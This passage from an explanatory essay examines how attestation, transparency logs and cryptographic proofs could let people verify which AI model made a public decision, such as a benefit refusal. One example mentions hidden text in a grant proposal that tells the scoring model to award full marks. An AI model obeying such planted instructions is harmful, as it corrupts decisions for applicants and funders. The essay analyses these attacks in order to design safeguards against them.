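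TEEs can also help on servers whose graphics chips have no such protection. In *Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference*, Chen, Zeng and colleagues (2026) let an ordinary graphics chip do the heavy arithmetic while a protected processor checks the results. Earlier designs of this kind used the random-vector test for matrix products, and Chen and colleagues devised checks that work with floating-point numbers. In their comparison, zkLLM took about a hundred times as long as their method.

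Attested training could support the second half of the government's claim, about the data. The measured software would check each record against the published Merkle root, train the model, and sign a commitment to the finished weights. This would cover every step, so the developer could not hide one false step among 100,000, whereas it can if an auditor only challenges steps at random. But Asad and Grunseid measured training on one server with eight chips, and the largest runs use thousands of chips that exchange data across a network.

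### Attested scores for research grants

Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, applies attestation to a public decision much like the benefit claim. A funding agency uses a language model to score research proposals, and a human panel then makes the decisions. The agency wants to keep the model and the scoring rules secret so that applicants can't tailor their proposals to them. Applicants want evidence that the agency used the declared model and rules on the proposal they sent. Bicakci's design has six steps:

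1. When the agency adopts its policy, it signs a manifest containing the hashes of the approved model, scoring rules, prompt and software. It enters the manifest in a transparency log, a public list that allows additions but exposes any later change.
2. When a proposal arrives, a program hashes the original file, reduces it to its visible text and hashes the result. It also records anything suspicious, such as hidden text that tells the model to award full marks.
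3. The TEE measures the model, rules, prompt and software as it loads them. A verifier independent of the agency compares the signed report with the manifest.
4. Inside the TEE, the software runs the model and hashes the exact input and output.
5. The software signs the hashes, the output, the attestation and a timestamp together as one bundle. It uses a key that it generated inside the TEE for that session, and the attestation certifies this key.
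6. The agency adds the bundle to an audit log that exposes deletions and changes.

An applicant who has the bundle can check it on a laptop. She hashes her own copy of the proposal, compares the measurements with the manifest, and confirms that the score she received is the one the software signed. But Bicakci's agency sends the bundle to an auditor, so the applicant would need a right to a copy.

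The program that cleans the files runs outside the TEE, so an auditor would have to repeat the cleaning to confirm that no part of the proposal was lost. The agency may also control the manifest that defines the correct configuration. Bicakci sees this as a conflict of interest and would prefer an independent custodian.

The bundle also doesn't show how many times the agency ran the model. If the model chooses words at random, its score can vary between runs, and the agency could keep only the lowest. To prevent this, the software could send every bundle to the log before anyone at the agency sees the score, and the log's operator could refuse a second bundle for the same proposal.

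### Keys taken from fully updated machines

Attestation depends on the signing keys staying inside the chips. In October 2025, Chuang, Seto and colleagues reported in *TEE.fail* that they had extracted attestation keys from Intel machines with every security update and the highest trust rating. They needed physical access to the server and less than $1,000 of equipment. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. With a stolen key, they could sign false reports on any computer.

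The researchers also ran AI work without any protection and still passed Nvidia's attestation. SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD* reports their explanation that Nvidia's system relies on the processor's protected virtual machine. A department with one stolen key could therefore run any model and send the claimant a report containing all the approved hashes.

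Both manufacturers replied that their products were never meant to resist such attacks. Intel's security announcement *TEE.fail* (2025) maintains the company's earlier position that physical attacks of this type are out of scope. AMD plans no mitigations for the same reason (*Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition*, 2025). Chuang and colleagues expect the attack to remain possible because, they report, Intel says no update can change how its current processors encrypt memory. The Hacker News (2025) reported that there was no evidence anyone had used the attack outside the laboratory.

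Intel's first TEEs had stronger memory encryption but could protect only 512 megabytes, far too little for a large language model. The server versions protect a terabyte or more. Allen and colleagues explain that the manufacturers gave up resistance to physical attacks in exchange for this capacity and speed.

Some attacks need no physical access. Allen and colleagues describe ÆPIC Leak, a flaw in Intel processors that let attackers extract secrets and forge attestations using only software. In 2026 Tom's Hardware reported a flaw called Fabricked, which a malicious cloud company could use to forge reports from AMD chips. Manufacturers can often fix such flaws with updates, so a verifier has to reject reports from machines that haven't installed them.

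### Checking where the machine stands

One proposed remedy for physical attacks is to verify a machine's location, which ordinary attestation does not do. According to the Ritual review, anyone can run Google's published firmware on an Intel server in a basement and get a report that looks the same as one from Google's data centre. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) notes that Nvidia's attestation doesn't show where the machine is either.

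Intel has specified a way for a data-centre operator to sign a statement that it controls a particular processor, but had not released the tools for it when the Ritual review appeared. A group of blockchain projects called Proof of Cloud instead relies on human witnesses to confirm that a named provider holds a particular machine. Its public register was not yet searchable, and visiting every processor is slow. Chuang and colleagues also mention a stricter rule, under which the verifier accepts reports only from listed processors in places known to be secure, so a key stolen from any other machine would be useless.

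These measures work well for the customers that server TEEs were designed to protect. A hospital that rents a cloud server may distrust the cloud company's software and administrators but trust the company to keep intruders away from the hardware. The benefit claimant, however, distrusts the department itself. If the department runs the model in its own server room, its staff can spend as long as they like with the machines, and a location check would only confirm that they have this access.

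Renting servers from a large cloud company would put the hardware out of the department's reach, but the claimant would then have to trust the cloud company. That is an improvement if the company has no stake in her claim. But a government may be able to put secret legal pressure on a company within its jurisdiction. The Ritual review gives the example of national security letters, in which the US government demands records and forbids the recipient to disclose the demand. The government issued over 11,000 in 2023. The review argues that a cloud company under such pressure could tamper with the systems around the TEE. However, an order to help falsify benefit decisions would go much further than an order to hand over records, and it would require many more people to keep quiet.

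Everyone also has to trust the manufacturer. Allen and colleagues point out that the protocol would not stop a manufacturer and a spy agency from jointly issuing valid attestations for an unprotected machine. The manufacturer also runs the services that supply reference values and revocation notices, so a court checking a report ten years later would need saved copies of both. A proof of inference avoids these problems because owning the computer or making its chips doesn't help anyone forge one.

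### The case for using attestation anyway

Defenders of TEEs argue that a physical attack is hard to carry out in a well-run data centre. The attacker would have to get equipment past guards and biometric locks, attach it to a working server and leave with the results, and several people would probably know. The Ritual review describes the failures of TEEs at length but still considers it reasonable to rely on data-centre security against most threats. It also quotes Dionna Glaze, who worked on these systems at Google and rejects the idea that a TEE means customers no longer have to trust the host. In her view, a TEE is meant to make it too expensive for the host to secretly hand over customers' data, since a single whistleblower could ruin the company.

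Attestation also guards against more ordinary failures. Without it, a contractor can load the wrong version of the model by mistake, or an employee can edit a score afterwards, and leave no evidence. An attested report can be false only if someone deliberately attacks the hardware or there is an unpatched flaw. This is a considerable gain for a government department, where error and corner-cutting are probably more common than sabotage, and it adds a few per cent to the computing cost.

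Physical inspection could reduce the remaining risk. Auditors could record the identity of each processor, seal the servers, keep them in a room that the department's staff can't enter alone, and inspect them again without notice. The public checking program would accept reports only from the recorded processors. The claimant would then depend on the inspectors, so having several inspecting bodies with different interests would help.

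Another option is to have several operators run the model, because, as in Verde, one honest operator is enough to reveal a false decision. Bicakci suggests using chips from different manufacturers for important decisions, which would also make one stolen key less useful. But the Ritual review notes that each additional operator holding the secret weights is another place they can leak from.

The department could also combine attestation with proofs. It could attest all 1,000 decisions each day, publish commitments to them, and then prove ten chosen using a public source of random numbers. With a publicly checkable prover as fast as zkLLM, ten proofs would take a little over two hours on one A100. If 1 per cent of the attested decisions differed from what the committed model would have decided, the 300 decisions selected in a month would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one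 of them. The attested runs would have to use the same rounded model as the proofs.

This sample would probably miss a single falsified refusal. The claimant would therefore need the right to demand a proof of the decision in her own case. Each proof takes about 13 minutes, so one A100 could produce a hundred a day.

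## Is the proof about the model people actually get?

If the department sends the claimant a proof and the charity's software accepts it, she knows that the weights behind some published commitment produced the refusal in her letter from her file. She doesn't yet know whether that commitment belongs to the audited model, or whether the same model handled her neighbour's claim. Ansari treats lying about which model is running as a separate threat, and found none of the twenty mechanisms in that study adequate against a deployer with the resources of a capable state. A welfare office has fewer resources, but it can produce valid proofs about a model other than the audited one without breaking any cryptography.

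### Four ways to prove the wrong thing

The department could show different commitments to different people. The auditors' report contains C, but most claimants would read the report on the department's website, which could serve visitors from one town a copy altered to show another commitment, C′. Claimants there would get decisions from a stricter model committed to by C′, along with valid proofs that refer to C′. Every check would pass, so a claimant who looked only at her own screen couldn't tell that anything was wrong.

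Proofs take a lot of computation, so the department might attach them to only some decisions. If it chooses which ones, it can run the audited model on those and a cheaper model on the rest. Producing proofs on request is better, but a proof of inference shows only that the audited weights give this answer for this file. It doesn't show which model the department used to make the decision. The department could decide every claim with another model and later produce proofs from the audited one wherever the two agree. It would be unable to prove its decision only where they disagree, so a missing proof has to count against it.

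The contractor may replace the model after the audit without any bad intent. For example, the auditors might finish in March, and in June the contractor might retrain the model on newer claims and publish a new commitment. If the charity's program downloads the current commitment from the department and doesn't compare it with the one in the auditors' report, every proof will still pass even though nobody has audited the new model.

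The department can also change the result without changing the weights, either through hidden instructions or through the programs around the model. These programs may scan the claimant's papers into text, fetch her payment history, or turn the model's output into a decision. Suppose the model gives each claim a fraud score between 0 and 1, and a separate program refuses claims above 0.7. If the department lowers the limit to 0.6, the program will now refuse a claim with a score of 0.65, even though the proof of that score is still valid.

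*Where Did My Tokens Go?* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examines a similar problem in the bills customers receive for using language models. A broker often stands between the customer and the company that runs the model. The broker can rewrite the request, send it to a cheaper model, or charge for one call twice and leave out another. In the double-charging case, each receipt is genuine, so a program that checks the receipts one at a time and adds up the charges will accept the bill.

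### A list that everyone can compare

A transparency log makes it hard to show different commitments to different people. The project transparency.dev, which develops open-source software for these logs, defines one as a list that only grows and is the same for everyone, with short proofs of inclusion and consistency. For the benefit model, each entry would contain a commitment, the model's name and a date. The log's operator builds a Merkle tree over the entries and signs the new root whenever the list grows.

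The claimant's program accepts a commitment only if it comes with a proof of inclusion in the log. This proof is a short list of neighbouring hashes, like the one that shows a record belongs to the training data. For a log of a million entries, the list has about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes.

A proof of consistency shows that a later log extends an earlier one. Suppose the charity saved the signed root R₄ when the log had four entries, and the log now has six. The operator hashes entries five and six together into a value h and sends h to the charity. The charity computes H(R₄ ∘ h) and compares the result with the new signed root. If the operator had altered or removed any of the first four entries, it could not find a value of h that made the two match.

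However, an operator could keep two logs, each of which only grows, and show one to claimants and the other to auditors. To expose this, people who have seen different copies need to compare them. Two different signed roots for the same number of entries prove misconduct, since an honestly kept log has only one root at each length.

Outside organisations called witnesses can make the comparison routine. A witness keeps the last root it signed, and signs a new one only after checking that no earlier entries in the log have been changed or removed. Suppose the claimant's program requires signatures from three of five witnesses, perhaps universities and newspapers. Two conflicting versions of the log would need six signatures in total, so at least one witness would have to sign both.

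Even a properly run log can contain a commitment to a terrible model. transparency.dev's *Transparency Logs* describes four necessary checks, three of the operator's conduct and one of whether the entries are safe to rely on. It warns that people often do only some of these checks and believe they have verified the log. If the department logs C′, the commitment to the stricter model, next to C, both have valid proofs of inclusion. The public will learn of the stricter model only if somebody reads the entries and asks the auditors what C′ is.

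### From web certificates to servers

Web browsers already depend on logs of this kind. When a browser connects to a bank, it receives a certificate in which a company that the browser's maker trusts confirms that a public key belongs to the bank's web address. In 2011 intruders at one of these companies, DigiNotar, issued false certificates for Google and other sites. Google had no public list to check for them. Its engineers then designed Certificate Transparency, which records certificates in public logs that website owners can search for any they never requested.

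Browsers still take part of this on trust. According to Sachde, they accept signed promises of inclusion from two logs and rely on the operators to keep those promises, rather than looking up every certificate in the log. Device makers also decide which logs to accept. Apple, for example, monitors the logs in its programme for compliance and may reject any log at its discretion.

The same approach works for the software on a server. *Runtime transparency* (Strömberg, 2024) traces it to the "transparent server" that the cryptographer Hal Finney proposed in about 2001. In Project Oak (Google, 2023), the user's program checks the server's attestation and confirms that the software has an entry in a transparency log before sending any data.

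### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple brought this kind of check to ordinary phone users. Its Private Cloud Compute (PCC) servers handle AI requests that are too demanding for the models on an iPhone, iPad or Mac. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the company's description of the design from June 2024, explains how a request travels:

1. Before Apple seals a server, it takes high-resolution images of the components. It checks the machine again at the data centre, with an outside observer monitoring the process, and then certifies keys held in the server's security chip.
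2. Apple publishes the measurements (hashes) of all the code that runs on these servers in a transparency log.
3. The user's phone asks for available servers and receives a small selection. The request carries nothing that identifies the user, and a relay that another company operates hides the phone's internet address.
4. The phone checks each server's certificate and attestation, and compares the measurements with the log.
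5. The phone encrypts the user's request so that only servers that passed can read it. It won't send data to a server that failed.
6. The server answers and deletes the request. It has no remote login for administrators and no general-purpose logging.

Hiding the user's identity also makes it harder to treat people differently. The software that picks the servers has no information about who sent a request, so it can't steer one person's requests to a tampered machine. This would be hard for the benefit department to copy, because it already holds each claimant's file and has to write back to her.

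Apple promised to publish the software images within 90 days of the log entry, or sooner if the relevant update is available. A phone may therefore send data to software that no outsider has inspected yet. But Apple can't substitute a cleaner version when it publishes the image, because the original's hash is already in the log.

Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes the tools the company released for outside researchers in October 2024. Anyone with a suitable Mac and 16 gigabytes of memory can use them to check the log's consistency, download each release, start it on a simulated server and modify it to see how it behaves. Apple also released the source code of some security components. It offers up to $1 million for an attack that remotely runs arbitrary code on the servers, and $100,000 for a way to run code that the attestation doesn't cover.

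At first PCC ran only on Apple's own chips. In March 2026, MacRumors' *Apple Asks Google to Run Siri on Its Servers* relayed a report that these chips, designed for consumer devices, were poorly suited to models as large as Google's Gemini, and that PCC took longer to update than other servers. In June, Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* announced that some requests would run in Google's data centres, on Nvidia graphics chips and Intel processors.

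Apple keeps a second append-only list there that records every machine in the service. This list makes keys stolen from other machines much less useful. For parts that could leak users' data, the attestation also depends on at least two independent manufacturers. Apple said it would phase in these protections over a summer preview.

### What the phone's check leaves open

For privacy, PCC is a large improvement on a company's promise. A phone sends a request only to servers that attest to publicly logged software, and researchers can search that software for leaks. Users still have to trust Apple about the hardware, because Apple certifies the servers' keys and could certify a key it created outside any real server. Part of the assurance about the hardware comes from a conventional audit by Ernst & Young, included in Apple's *Management’s Report of Its Assertions on the Effectiveness of Its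 Controls* (2026), which covers the company's controls over preparing the servers during the year to April 2026. Attestation can also miss tampering. Clubic's *Il reçoit 150 000 dollars pour avoir réussi à hacker Apple* reports that a researcher found a flaw, since fixed, that let a tampered server in Apple's test environment produce the same attestation as a clean one.

Another possible improvement is to have witnesses sign Apple's log, which one reader requested in *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*, a forum thread about the release of the tools. Without those signatures, protection against Apple showing people two different versions of the log depends on whether researchers and users' phones happen to compare what they received.

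Users learn much less about the model. Apple's list of what it will publish covers code and software images but doesn't mention weights. The research tools run "demonstration models", so a researcher can study how the server treats a request but not how the production model would answer it. Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024), a review by a security company, repeated the cryptographer Matthew Green's point that it was unclear which machine-learning code Apple would release. Trail of Bits researchers had shown that an attack can replace a model's weights when a program loads them. Apple protects its model files against alteration, but that only keeps the model as Apple made it.

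A server's settings can also matter. A 2026 contents list of Apple's security guide, which ConductAtlas reproduces, includes a chapter on properties that operators can configure while a server is running and on files that Apple distributes to manage the server's behaviour. Two servers with the same software may therefore behave differently. None of this is a defect in a privacy service, but if the benefit department copied PCC exactly, the claimant would know that her file had not leaked without learning whether the model had treated it fairly.

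### Meta and Google

Meta's Private Processing, announced in April 2025, applies AI to WhatsApp messages on protected servers. According to sysdesign-wiki, Meta publishes the software image, and a third party keeps a log of the approved hashes. The server receives the session keys only if its attestation matches that log. Because a third party keeps the log, it is harder for Meta to show users a false copy of it.

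In December 2025, *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* noted that Meta's builds were still not fully reproducible. Outsiders who compile the published source code don't get exactly the file that the servers run, so they can't confirm that the file matches the code. The essay points out that changing a single instruction could be enough to add a back door. It raises the same objection to Apple's partial release of source code.

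Google launched Private AI Compute in November 2025 to run its Gemini models on its own chips. For the initial release, Google relied on an outside auditor's approval of the design and listed further transparency and attestation as future work. NCC Group (2025), a security consultancy, reported spending 21 person-days reviewing the system's architecture and 64 reviewing selected components, including its transparency log. Users of that release therefore relied more on auditors' judgement than on checks their own devices could make.

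### Tying proofs to each decision

For the benefit model, the log would need an entry for every change to any part of the system. Each entry would contain the commitment to the weights, the hashes of the hidden instructions and surrounding programs, the limit above which the department refuses a claim, the date the change takes effect, and an auditor's signature. The charity's program would look up the entry in force on the date of the claimant's letter and warn her if no auditor had signed it. A proof of inference usually covers only the model, but attestation could show that the logged programs were the ones that handled her file.

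An audit can take months, which would be a problem for urgent changes. The department could mark the entry for such a change as unaudited and accept a deadline for the audit, much as Apple allows itself 90 days to publish software. If the version later failed its audit, claimants refused under that version could ask for a new decision.

Each decision also has to leave a record that the department can't alter later. Du and colleagues propose a system that lets the provider commit to the details of a computation when it answers and produce the proof only if an auditor asks. In a test with eight model calls, this reduced the protocol's delay from 1.20 seconds to 8.65 milliseconds. The proofs in that test were limited in scope, so the test doesn't show how long it would take to prove whole answers from a large model. The benefit department would have to store the committed data until the period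 for challenges ended, and losing the data would count as failing the check.

Du and colleagues also require exactly one receipt for each call that the provider is known to have accepted. If the broker leaves out a receipt, someone who kept a signed record of the call can expose the omission by sending that record directly to the auditor. Signed decision letters could serve the same purpose if each had a serial number and the log contained one commitment for each number. A claimant whose number was missing from the log would then have evidence of the omission.

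Claimants could then choose which decisions the department must prove. Suppose the department has issued 100 decisions that the audited model would not have given, and each claimant has a 2 per cent chance of demanding a proof. The chance that nobody demands one is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13 per cent. But the department might guess who is unlikely to ask, such as people without an adviser, and confine those decisions to them. A random draw from all the decisions, using public random numbers, would cover those people too.

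The check also has to be easy enough that it gets done. Google's *Pixel Binary Transparency Technical Details Page* tells users to install a programming language and a developers' tool on a computer so they can check a Pixel phone's firmware against its public log. Apple's phones run their check automatically with every request, and the client software of Tinfoil, a company that runs models in TEEs, checks the server before sending data. A claimant could scan a code on her letter with an app from a charity, though she would then have to trust whoever wrote the app.

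Apple's phone can withhold the user's data if a check fails. The claimant can't do the same, because the department already has her file and she needs the money. Her check would have practical effect only if the law attached a consequence to failure, for instance by suspending a refusal until the department supplied a valid proof from an audited version of the system.

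## Which claims about a model can a proof settle?

If the department logs every version of its system and can prove each decision, the claimant can confirm that the audited model refused her. She probably cares more about whether that model is accurate and fair, and whether somebody taught it to disfavour people like her. Cryptographers have built proof systems for some of these claims, each of which replaces the claim in words with a computation on committed data. Even if programmers implement that computation correctly, the proof settles only the part of the claim that the computation captures.

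| Claim in words | What a proof can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| This is the audited model | The weights behind C produced this decision from this file | Whether the audit was any good |
| It scored 94% on a committed test | The weights behind C gave the listed answer in 940 of 1,000 committed cases | Whether the listed answers are right, and how the model does on other cases |
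| Its decisions are fair | Two groups' grant rates differ by no more than a stated limit | Whether this is the right formula, and whether the records about people are true |
| Its training data contained no political instructions | No record in the committed data exceeded a stated score on a committed text filter | What the filter misses, and whether the records are genuine |
| It serves the public well | Some chosen statistics | Which statistics matter, and how much |

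### Test scores

Peng and colleagues use the term "verifiable testing" for proofs that a reported score comes from a declared test set and a committed model. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) shows how to produce them for many kinds of model. The provider makes a separate proof of inference, including a hash of the weights, for each test case. It then publishes all the proofs together, or produces one further proof that they are valid and that the results give the stated score.

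Proving one answer took 0.3 seconds for a network with 3,600 weights and 46 minutes for a language model with 250,000 weights. At that rate, proving a test of 1,000 one-word answers from the small language model would take a month. zkLLMPoT's estimated proving time for a 13-billion-weight model is about two minutes, if the test fits into one forward pass.

A single proof of the total hides the individual answers, which makes the model harder to copy, while the full bundle lets outsiders calculate other figures from those answers. South and colleagues describe a face-recognition system whose overall accuracy conceals much better results for white and male faces. The benefit model's 94 per cent accuracy allows 60 errors in 1,000 cases. If 20 of the 1,000 cases concern people with a rare illness, the model could get all 20 wrong, and nobody could tell from the total.

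Somebody also has to supply the right answers for the test. If these are officials' past decisions, a score of 94 per cent measures how often the model's answers match those decisions, including the mistaken ones.

If the auditors drew the 1,000 cases at random from last year's claims, the model's accuracy on all of last year's claims is probably between 92.5 and 95.5 per cent. The proof doesn't cover how the auditors drew the cases, and the estimate doesn't extend to new kinds of claim, such as those that follow a change in the law. A model can also do well on a test its developer knows and badly elsewhere. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) reports a certified accuracy of over 99 per cent on a known test set and under 30 per cent on fresh cases from the same source. The paper's remedy is test data that are independent of both the model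 and its training data.

### Fairness

Nobody can prove that a model is fair without first choosing a formula. One common formula, demographic parity, compares how often two groups receive a favourable decision. For groups a and b and a published limit θ, it requires

|Pr(grant | a) − Pr(grant | b)| ≤ θ.

If the model grants 420 of 600 claims from men and 268 of 400 from women, the rates are 70 and 67 per cent. The model passes if θ is 5 percentage points.

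Franzese, Shamsabadi and Haddadi (2024), in *OATH*, designed a system that applies such formulas to the decisions people actually receive. It has three phases:

1. **Certification.** The provider commits to its model and a set of sample cases, and sets a pass mark for each group that keeps the gap small. It then proves to an auditor that the gap on the sample cases is within the limit.
2. **Answering.** Each client signs her request and the provider signs its answer. The client sends the auditor a hash that covers both.
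3. **Audit.** The provider proves to the auditor that the recorded decisions also meet the limit. Random checks test whether they came from the certified model and whether the provider altered the records.

Without the last phase, a provider could choose sample cases on which its model looks fair. Clients wait only about a quarter of a second. The audit takes 9.7 seconds per decision for a network with 42.5 million weights, so auditing a day's 1,000 benefit decisions would take under three hours. *FairProof*, an earlier system for a different notion of fairness (that similar people get similar treatment), needed about four minutes per answer for a network with 130 weights. *FairZK* (2025) reports proofs 96 to 161 times faster than OATH's in the cases it compared, when both methods ran on the same proof software.

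OATH's proofs are interactive, so the public would have to trust the auditor. Franzese and colleagues also assume that clients describe themselves truthfully and that the provider and the auditor don't collude. They consider the second assumption reasonable because the law severely punishes collusion between companies and regulators. It is less plausible for the benefit model, because the department and its auditor may belong to the same government.

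The choice of formula can matter more than the proof. Suppose 400 of 500 claimants in one town qualify for the benefit, and 300 of 500 in another. A model that decides every claim correctly grants 80 per cent in the first town and 60 per cent in the second, so it fails demographic parity. It passes another common test, equality of opportunity, which compares grant rates only among people who qualify. To meet demographic parity, the department would have to refuse people who qualify or pay people who don't. Setting a separate pass mark for each group, as OATH does, may also be legally discriminatory when the groups are, for example, men and women. A proof can show that the department met its chosen formula, but lawmakers or courts have to decide which formula is right.

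### Explanations

The claimant may also want to know why the model refused her. A popular method called LIME gives an approximate answer by making many slightly altered copies of her file, running the model on each, and fitting a weighted sum to the results. The copies closest to the original count most in the fit. If the sum gives her savings a weight of −0.6 and her age a weight of −0.1, the explanation is that her savings counted most against her.

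A department that expects to be sued has a reason to manipulate the explanation. It could run a different model for the explanations, or pick altered copies that make the refusal look harmless. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) prevents both. The department commits to the model's weights and fixes LIME's settings before it receives any files. The department and the claimant both contribute to the random numbers that determine the altered copies, so neither side can choose them. The department then proves that it ran the committed model on those copies and that the weights published in the explanation fit the results best. It doesn't have to prove every step of finding the best fit, because confirming that a fit is the best takes less work.

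In their tests, a proof took at most 1.5 minutes to generate and 0.12 seconds to check, and was 13 kilobytes long. The models were random forests and fully connected neural networks, which are much simpler than language models.

The proof shows that the department followed LIME, but LIME can miss the reason for a decision. If the model rejects every altered copy of the claimant's file, LIME has no differences to explain. Yadav and colleagues offer a variant that first searches for the nearest file with the opposite decision and explains the model's behaviour there. Even then, a correct explanation that names the claimant's postcode won't show that the postcode stands in for her ethnicity. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that many problems with explanations persist even when the provider follows the method perfectly.

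### What the training data contained

To prove that the training data contained no political instructions, someone must first write a test for "political instruction" that a program can apply to each record. The test could be a list of phrases or a second model that scores each text. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) describes ZkAudit, a system that can prove the result of such a test. The developer first publishes a proof of training. An outsider then proposes an audit function F, and the developer publishes the result of F(data, weights) with a proof that the audit used the same data and weights as the training proof.

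Waiwitlikhit and colleagues tried this on small image classifiers and a film recommender:

| Audit | What the developer proves | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Censorship | How highly the recommender ranks an item, to within 1 percentage point | $10.59 |
| Copyright | That no training image closely resembles a given work | $108 |
| Demographics | Summary statistics about the people or things in the training data | $108 |
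| Counterfactual | How recommendations change when the developer retrains with altered inputs | $8,456 |

Even the most expensive of these audits costs less than a thousandth of the $13 million cited as the average cost of a financial audit for a large US company. The copyright audit covered about 1,000 images at roughly ten cents each. At that price per item, screening 100,000 past benefit decisions would cost about $10,000, and screening a billion web texts about $100 million.

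A filter might catch a record with an instruction to treat claims from a certain town as suspicious. But if officials had refused people from that town for years for political reasons, the records of those decisions would pass the filter because they contain no instructions, and the model would still learn to refuse people from the town. The formal statement would be true even though the model had learned what the public feared.

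Proofs about training data also don't establish where the data came from. A commitment fixes which records the developer used, but if the contractor invents 10,000 past decisions and commits to them, every later proof about them can still be valid. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues state that ZkAudit doesn't protect against manipulated data.

If each benefit office's computer signs a decision when an official makes it, the contractor can prove that every training record carries a valid signature. A signature shows where a record came from, but the official may still have entered something false. Allen and colleagues make the same point about software that fetches data from the web, which can show that a weather report came from a particular site but not that it rained. They add that a source's reputation is often a good guide to the quality of its data.

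Genuine records can also mislead when someone has selected them. Suppose the offices signed 100,000 decisions and the contractor trained only on the 60,000 harshest. Every signature would still be valid. If the offices numbered their decisions, the contractor could also be required to prove that none were missing. Someone would still have to compare the collection with all past claims to check a label such as "a representative sample of past claims".

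### When the right answer comes from outside

The proofs described so far concern computations on data that the prover already holds. Whether a claimant is fit for work is harder to prove, because it depends on a doctor's judgement. Suppose the department wants to convince the public that a doctor would agree with a refusal, without revealing the claimant's medical file. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) proves that no method can do this in general. The result covers any claim whose correctness depends on an outside source of answers that both prover and verifier can consult, such as a person or a laboratory experiment.

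They explain the argument with a table. Imagine a company that claims to have designed a drug molecule that passes every safety test, and wants to keep the molecule's structure secret. The table has one row for each possible structure and one column for each test. A laboratory will report any result, but only to someone who tells it the structure. A tiny version, with four structures and two tests, might look like this:

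| Structure | Test 1 | Test 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | Pass | Fail |
| B | Fail | Fail |
| C | Fail | Pass |
| D | Fail | Pass |

No structure passes both tests, so the company's claim is false. To cheat, the company picks a row at random, say C, and sends exactly the messages an honest company would send if C had passed both. Unless the verifier asks the laboratory about row C, she sees the same messages and laboratory results whether the company is honest or cheating, so she makes the same decision either way. A reliable method must accept the honest company and reject the cheat, so it has to make her ask about row C. To ask, she must know that the molecule is C, which is the secret.

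The table in the proof has as many rows as there are possible patterns of test results. With four rows, she could ask about all of them. With 100 tests, the table would have 2 to the power of 100 rows, and she would have almost no chance of hitting the right one by luck. Each result is an independent coin toss, so in a large table the chance that no row passes every test is about 37 per cent, which makes true and false claims both common.

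The result holds even if the verifier is allowed to work for much longer than the original computation took. It also holds for a weaker form of privacy, in which she may learn part of the secret as long as she can't work out the whole. Adding an opponent who argues against the claim doesn't help. An opponent who knows the secret could reveal it, and if the opponent doesn't know it, the verifier could play that role herself, which leaves the case with one prover.

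However, the theorem assumes that results are independent and random, so nobody can learn anything about one row from another. Real results are more predictable, because similar molecules often behave alike and doctors follow guidelines. The theorem shows that no method works for every computation of this kind, but one might still exist for a particular medical question. If the department can write the doctors' guidelines as a program, it can prove that a refusal follows them, because checking this is an ordinary computation, like the audits in OATH and ZkAudit. But the proof would show only that the refusal follows the guidelines, and a doctor who read the file might disagree with them.

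### Signed judgements

Chiesa and colleagues also prove that the obstacle disappears if the outside judge signs each answer. In the benefit case, this would work as follows:

1. The department sends a doctor the file and a question about it.
2. The doctor answers and signs the question and answer together.
3. The department proves that it holds a file, questions, answers and valid signatures, and that the answers support its decision.

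The verifier needs only the doctor's public key. She doesn't have to ask the doctor the question herself, so she doesn't have to see the file. The method works for every computation of this kind, assuming only a secure hash function, and the proof is quick to check.

In exchange, the signer sees the confidential file, and everyone has to trust the signer to sign only genuine answers and keep the private key safe. The theorem also assumes that the judge always gives the same answer to the same question, but doctors disagree. The department could send one file to five doctors and use only the signature that supports a refusal, and its proof would still be valid. To prevent this, an independent body could assign one doctor to each case at random and number the requests.

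### Provable claims and important ones

Signed judgements would let the department prove more of what matters to the public, such as how often independent doctors disagree with the model. But such numbers aren't enough to decide whether the model serves the public well. Suppose that, by the doctors' judgement, one model wrongly refuses 100 people a year and wrongly pays 50, while another wrongly refuses 40 and wrongly pays 200. Proofs could establish all four numbers, but people could still disagree about which model is better, because they disagree about how much worse it is to leave a sick person without money than to pay someone who doesn't qualify.

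One objection to the whole approach is therefore that a department that can prove a test score and a small fairness gap will advertise them, and many people will take them as proof that the system is good. Even researchers can overstate what a proof establishes. In a summary for lay readers at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2025, Yadav and colleagues wrote that ExpProof ensures explanations are "truthful". Their proof establishes the much narrower claim that the provider followed LIME correctly.

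The Volkswagen scandal of 2015 shows how much harm the confusion can do. The company programmed its diesel engines to recognise a laboratory test and change their performance during it (Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025, *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything*). A proof that the laboratory figures were correct would have been valid and made the deception more convincing.

Scaramuzza and colleagues nevertheless see a use for narrow proofs. They distinguish technical audits, which measure properties such as accuracy, from legal audits, which assess compliance with the law. They note that legal auditors typically rely on technical evidence. A proved fact can therefore support a wider human investigation. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues likewise present their audits as examples that need to be combined with other work on transparency. South and colleagues say a proved score is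 "only as useful as the evaluation itself".

This reply is persuasive when somebody carries out the wider investigation. In the Volkswagen case, researchers exposed the gap by measuring emissions on the road and comparing them with the laboratory results. An ombudsman investigating refusals in one town could start from proved facts about which model produced the decisions, which records the contractor used and how grant rates differed. She could then spend her time interviewing claimants and asking whether the differences were justified, rather than arguing with the department about its logs. But the objection is right if the department publishes proofs and the government cuts the ombudsman's budget because the system is "verified".

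If the department chooses what it must prove, it will probably pick the tests and formulas on which its model does well. ZkAudit lets an outsider propose the audit function, but the developer can decline to answer. A law could require the department to answer reasonable requests from claimants' groups, and a court could settle disputes over which requests would reveal too much.

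## What must a person who runs the checker still take on trust?

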